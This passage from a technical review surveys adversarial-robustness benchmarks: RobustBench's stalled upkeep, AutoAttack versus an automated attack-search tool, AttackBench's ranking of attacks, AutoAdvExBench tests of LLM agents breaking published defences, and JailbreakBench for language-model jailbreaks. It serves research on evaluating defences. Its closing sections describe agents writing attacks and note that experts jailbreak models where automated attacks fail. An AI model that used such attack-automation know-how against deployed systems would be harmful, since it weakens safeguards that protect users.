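Training data can hide some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Synthetic images raised the clean accuracy of the robust WideResNet-70-16 from 85.29% to 93.25%, and Bunzel compares robust networks trained on such images with ordinary networks, most of which were trained without them. If synthetic images would also help an ordinary network, adversarial training lowers accuracy by more than the matched figures show.

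### An open contest or a controlled comparison?

An open contest suits someone who wants the most robust model available and doesn't need to know whether the robustness came from the loss function or from 300 million training images. They should still check the model's clean accuracy and how much compute it takes to run. The open rules also let researchers discover how much synthetic images help. A benchmark that banned these images would have excluded the largest recent gains on CIFAR-10.

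The same ranking can mislead someone who wants to choose a training method. A model trained with a new method on 50,000 images could beat the best result so far for that amount of data, 58.09%, by five points and still rank only 21st. The developers of the top models may have used an older method with more hardware.

Readers can make a partly controlled comparison by searching the table for one architecture. Among WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without extra images, real or synthetic, robust accuracy rose from 44.04% for Mądry's method to 58.04% for the best later one. This 14-point gain is almost half of the total since 2017, and it came from changes in training, including its length, rather than more data or a larger network. The top-ranked model is another 15.7 points ahead, and most of that difference probably comes from scale and better synthetic images.

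A fully controlled benchmark like Pan and Yao's separates these causes more clearly, but it tests methods at only one fixed scale. The best method for a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 images may not be the best for a network 20 times larger trained on 300 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues compared network sizes at several levels of computation. Comparing methods in the same way would directly test whether the best method changes with scale, but few groups have enough compute to do it.

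RobustBench could make its open table more informative without banning anything. It could ask submitters for the number and source of their training images, the number of parameters and the amount of training computation, all of which they already know. It could also ask for the clean accuracy of the same network after ordinary training on the same images. That extra run would take about a ninth as much computation as the adversarial one, by Bartoldson and colleagues' count of operations.

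## Who updates the leaderboard, and can attacks be automated?

In 2021, Croce and colleagues published a maintenance plan for RobustBench that cost two dollars a month. The money paid for 100 gigabytes of Google Drive storage, of which the trained models used about 24. GitHub hosts the website and code for free, and the evaluations ran on GPU servers that the research groups already had. Croce and colleagues expected other researchers to submit new models and attacks, and wrote instructions for doing so. They also said that a leaderboard is useful only if it reflects the latest advances, but their plan didn't budget for the time someone would spend updating it.

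### What happened to the plan

In 2021, RobustBench listed 63 CIFAR-10 models and six ImageNet models for l-infinity attacks. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models and 30 robust ImageNet models. But none of the 186 models in his four tables came from a paper published after 2024.

The slightly smaller collection of downloadable models shows when the additions slowed. Each model's name includes a year, usually that of its paper:

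| Year in the name | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | CIFAR-10, l2 | CIFAR-100, l-infinity | ImageNet, l-infinity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2020 | 21 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 43 |
| 2021 | 25 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| 2022 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 24 |
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 27 |
| 2024 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 19 |

The totals for 2020 and 2021 are high partly because the maintainers filled the new tables with existing models, starting from an older list of AutoAttack results. After that, CIFAR-10 entries declined while ImageNet entries increased. Entries stopped suddenly after 2024, when the total was still 19.

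RobustBench never replaced AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues had promised to adopt any other attack that needed no tuning and did consistently better with similar computation. The pair of attacks that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024 arguably qualified, because it was faster than AutoAttack and slightly stronger on every model they tried. There were still good reasons to keep AutoAttack, because the improvements were tiny and the pair has no black-box attack, so it would miss some of the gradient masking that Square Attack exposes.

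The new leaderboards did not appear either. Croce and colleagues had named four candidates:

- sparse changes, which affect only a few pixels or one patch of the image
- several norms at once
- corruptions optimised against each model
- a broad set of changes that the model did not see in training

RobustBench's developers also hoped to test defences that adapt to each input, and hoped the design would spread to tasks such as image segmentation and malware detection. The documentation for version 1.1.1 still has only l-infinity, l2 and corruption tables. Dai's group covered much of the second and fourth ideas in a separate project, MultiRobustBench. The last news item RobustBench lists is the corruption update of May 2022.

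### Why did new entries stop?

Poor upkeep would explain a sudden stop. When an index of scientific software last checked Croce and colleagues' repository, nobody had changed the code for 11 months. Users had opened seven issues (requests or bug reports) in a year, and issues took two months to close on average. One account had opened eight of the proposed code changes in the index, and no other account had opened more than two, so the project seems to rely heavily on one person. People were still downloading the software, 2,086 times in a month. RobustBench's FAQ describes the leaderboard as actively maintained.

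These figures don't show how many of the seven issues contained new models, so developers may also have stopped submitting models, though they were still training robust classifiers. Wu and colleagues, for example, scaled up adversarial training with synthetic images in 2025, but Bunzel's count includes no entry from that year.

Progress at the top had also slowed before the entries stopped. Between 2023 and 2024, the best score rose by 2.64 points in the CIFAR-10 l-infinity table, by 0.12 points (six images) in the ImageNet table, and not at all in the other two. The network behind the CIFAR-10 gain took more than five times as much computation as Wang's network from 2023, so few teams could hope to beat it. Slower progress can explain a drop in entries, but it doesn't explain well why they stopped completely, because most entries never led a table. One CIFAR-10 network from 2024 entered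 the table with a score of 58.09%, more than 15 points below the leader.

Many researchers had meanwhile moved to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes this shift and how the field at first reused its approach to images. Five of RobustBench's eight authors, including Croce, also worked on JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark for language models. The shift could have reduced both the number of submissions to RobustBench and the time available to process them.

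The decline after 2021 is consistent with slower progress and a change of interests, while the sudden stop after 2024 looks more like a lack of maintenance. Either way, fewer people are now available to write an attack for each new defence, so it matters more how much of that work can be automated.

### How Adaptive AutoAttack searches for an attack

Yao and colleagues built Adaptive AutoAttack in 2021 after noticing that researchers kept making adaptive attacks from the same parts. Their program chooses from three groups of parts:

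- **Changes to the network.** The program can remove any layer whose input and output have the same size. It can also keep the layer but compute the gradient through a substitute, which either passes values through unchanged or is a small network trained to imitate the layer.
- **Attack methods.** There are eight, from FGSM to Square Attack, with settings such as the number of steps, the number of restarts and averaging over random draws.
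- **Losses.** The attack can aim for any wrong class or a particular one, and can use logits or probabilities. One option is to match the logits of a normal image from another class, as Tramèr's group did to defeat The Odds are Odd.

The program uses the changed network only to find promising images. An image counts as an adversarial example only if it also fools the original network.

The choice of substitute can greatly affect how far an attack lowers accuracy. For a network with thermometer encoding, APGD reduced accuracy to 18.5% when the substitute passed values through unchanged, and to 3.7% when the substitute was a two-layer network trained to approximate the encoding.

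Trying every combination on every image would take too long. The program first picks the network change that most helps a default attack. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, using earlier results to choose promising settings. The best 16 are tested on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, and the program keeps the best one. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 for running all 64 combinations on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The program searches for an attack twice more, each time using only images that its chosen attacks have failed on, to produce a sequence of three attacks.

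### Results on 24 defences

The table gives robust accuracy for some of the 24 defences. The radius is 4/255 for image transformations and k-winners-take-all, and 8/255 or nearly that for the rest.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal, adversarial training | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| Carmon, adversarial training | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| Robust network with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% |
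| Image transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 64.91% | 63.56% |
| The same, with up to 30 seconds per image for each attack | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Stutz, with a detector | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| The same, with eight attacks instead of three | 77.64% | 26.87% |

On five highly ranked RobustBench models, the search changed AutoAttack's result by at most 0.08 points. Yao and colleagues point out that every attack it found for these models was a variant of APGD. The result supports using AutoAttack to evaluate ordinary adversarially trained networks, but the search covered only attacks built from its own set of components.

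The gains on other defences were often large, but some depended on extra computation. At its usual settings, the program beat AutoAttack by at least three points on nine defences. The published count is ten because it includes k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, where the program succeeded only after Yao and colleagues raised the time limit. The search and the attack then took about 64 hours, compared with under three for AutoAttack. Three of the nine were combinations that Yao and colleagues had made themselves by adding random rotation or an obfuscating step to an existing network.

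The program came close to some hand-built attacks even without the main technique they relied on. Tramèr's group had reduced one k-winners-take-all network to 0.16% accuracy. When Yao and colleagues ran the search without the method known to break this network, the program still reduced accuracy to 2.31%. Against Stutz's defence, the eight-attack version beat the best attack from the original paper, which had left accuracy at 31.6%.

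A leaderboard could adopt a search like this as its standard test. The search would choose a different attack for each model, but the list of parts, the search procedure and the time limit would stay the same. The search could also catch errors like those in the MeanSparse scores, because it automatically tries the kind of gradient substitute that exposed them.

Automated search would not save time on ordinary models, though. Yao and colleagues report that their attacks run 1.5 to 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack on the five RobustBench models, but those figures exclude the time spent searching for the attacks. With the search included, their method was slower than AutoAttack on all five. For Gowal's network, the search took 761 minutes and the attack 226, or 987 in total, while AutoAttack took 818. A maintainer might therefore run AutoAttack on every model and use the search only on those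 with unusual components.

### Which attack is strongest?

RobustBench would need evidence that another attack is better to replace AutoAttack. Papers on new attacks rarely provide it, because they use different models, measures and amounts of computation. AttackBench addresses this with a leaderboard that ranks attacks instead of defences. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results for 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Each attack gets the same limit on forward and backward passes through the network. AttackBench keeps the best image the attack finds within this limit, even if the attack later moves away from it.

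The ranking starts from local optimality, which measures how close an attack comes, on one model, to the best result from all the attacks combined. Suppose two attacks each look for the smallest change that fools a model on four images. The table gives invented sizes in brightness levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5.00 |
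| Attack B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Better of the two | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4.00 |

At a radius of 2, attack A fools one image and B fools none. At a radius of 5, B fools three and A fools two. A comparison at a single radius could therefore favour either attack. Local optimality takes all radii into account. If $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ is the model's robust accuracy under attack $a$ at radius ε, and $\rho^*(\varepsilon)$ is its robust accuracy under all the attacks combined, the attack's shortfall is the area between the two curves:

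$$\int\big[\rho_a(\varepsilon)-\rho^*(\varepsilon)\big]\,d\varepsilon$$

In the example, this area is the difference between the averages. It is 1.00 for attack A and 0.75 for B, so B is closer to the best combined result. AttackBench rescales the area so that an attack with no shortfall scores 100%. It then ranks each attack by its global optimality, which is its average score over all the models.

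*AttackBench* (2024) lists l-infinity results for one model that show how much the software matters. Each of these attacks eventually fooled the model on at least 99.7% of the images, so success alone hardly separates them:

| Attack | Software | Local optimality |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted | Original code | 99.5% |
| APGD | Original code | 99.0% |
| FAB | Original code | 97.7% |
| PGD | AdvLib | 96.9% |
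| PGD | Foolbox | 95.4% |
| APGD | ART | 93.2% |
| PGD | TorchAttacks | 88.6% |
| PGD | ART | 77.4% |

PGD's score ranges from 77.4% to 96.9%, depending on the library. In another comparison on CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues found that APGD's optimality was 90.9% in AdvLib but 26% in ART. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A developer can therefore overestimate a defence by using a good attack from a library that implements it poorly. RobustBench avoids this problem by using one fixed version of the AutoAttack code.

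Cinà and colleagues identify APGD as one of four consistently strong attacks, which supports its place in AutoAttack. But AttackBench tests only gradient-based attacks and measures each one against the others. If a model masks its gradients well enough to stop all 102 attacks, an attack could score 100% while missing most of the adversarial examples.

### Language models that write attacks

Adaptive AutoAttack can only combine parts that people have already written. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run code and act on the results, could in principle study a new defence and write any parts the attack is missing. Carlini and colleagues tested this in AutoAdvExBench, using defences from published papers.

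Carlini and colleagues began with 612,495 papers and used automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe a defence. From these, they selected by hand 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code would not run, even after a few hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a Google self-study course.

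The agent gets a defence's code, 1,000 images and a radius, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It has to return altered versions of the images within that radius. An attack succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built one that works in four steps. The table shows how many of the 51 published defences it got through each step with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study:

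| Step | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Attack successfully with FGSM | 13 |
| Extend this to a successful PGD attack | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defences before it could test their robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the 24 course versions. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of them, but only about 13% of the published code. When gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never worked out how to repair them. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* has logs of individual attempts.

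Scores improved within months. In the July 2025 conference version, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the course versions, while an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. Language models have become much better at writing and running code since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

AutoAdvExBench is still a poor guide to how well agents would check a leaderboard. Carlini and colleagues deliberately included few variants of adversarial training, although such variants make up most of RobustBench's entries. Their definition of success is also too coarse for a ranking. The attack that moved a MeanSparse network out of first place lowered its accuracy by only about two points, so the benchmark would count it as a failure.

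RobustBench would be an easier setting for agents in some ways. Its downloadable models already run in one software library, so an agent could skip the step where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed most often. Language-model fees in the first version ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. At the higher price, one attempt on each of the 186 models in Bunzel's tables would cost less than $700, plus computing time. A failed attempt would prove little about a model's robustness, but the maintainers could verify a successful one by running the model on the altered images.

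By 2026, inventing truly new attacks on language models could be fully automated, which Yao and colleagues had considered out of reach in 2021. *Claudini*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed the published ones.

### JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench applies much of RobustBench's design to language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. The benchmark has a fixed list of 100 such requests, a stated threat model and a standard procedure for judging the answers. Its public leaderboard covers attacks and defences. The benchmark also collects the inputs researchers used, so others can check their results.

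Some of the design does not transfer easily from image classifiers to language models. A program can check whether an image has changed by more than 8/255 and whether the classifier's answer matches the label. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, and JailbreakBench uses another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, so the judge's mistakes can also distort a score. A standard attack is also harder to choose. On images, simple algorithms such as PGD work far better than a person altering pixels by hand. With language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that human experts still routinely succeeded in 2025 where existing automated attacks had failed. A fixed automated test was therefore more likely to overrate a language model's defences than those of an ordinary robust image classifier.
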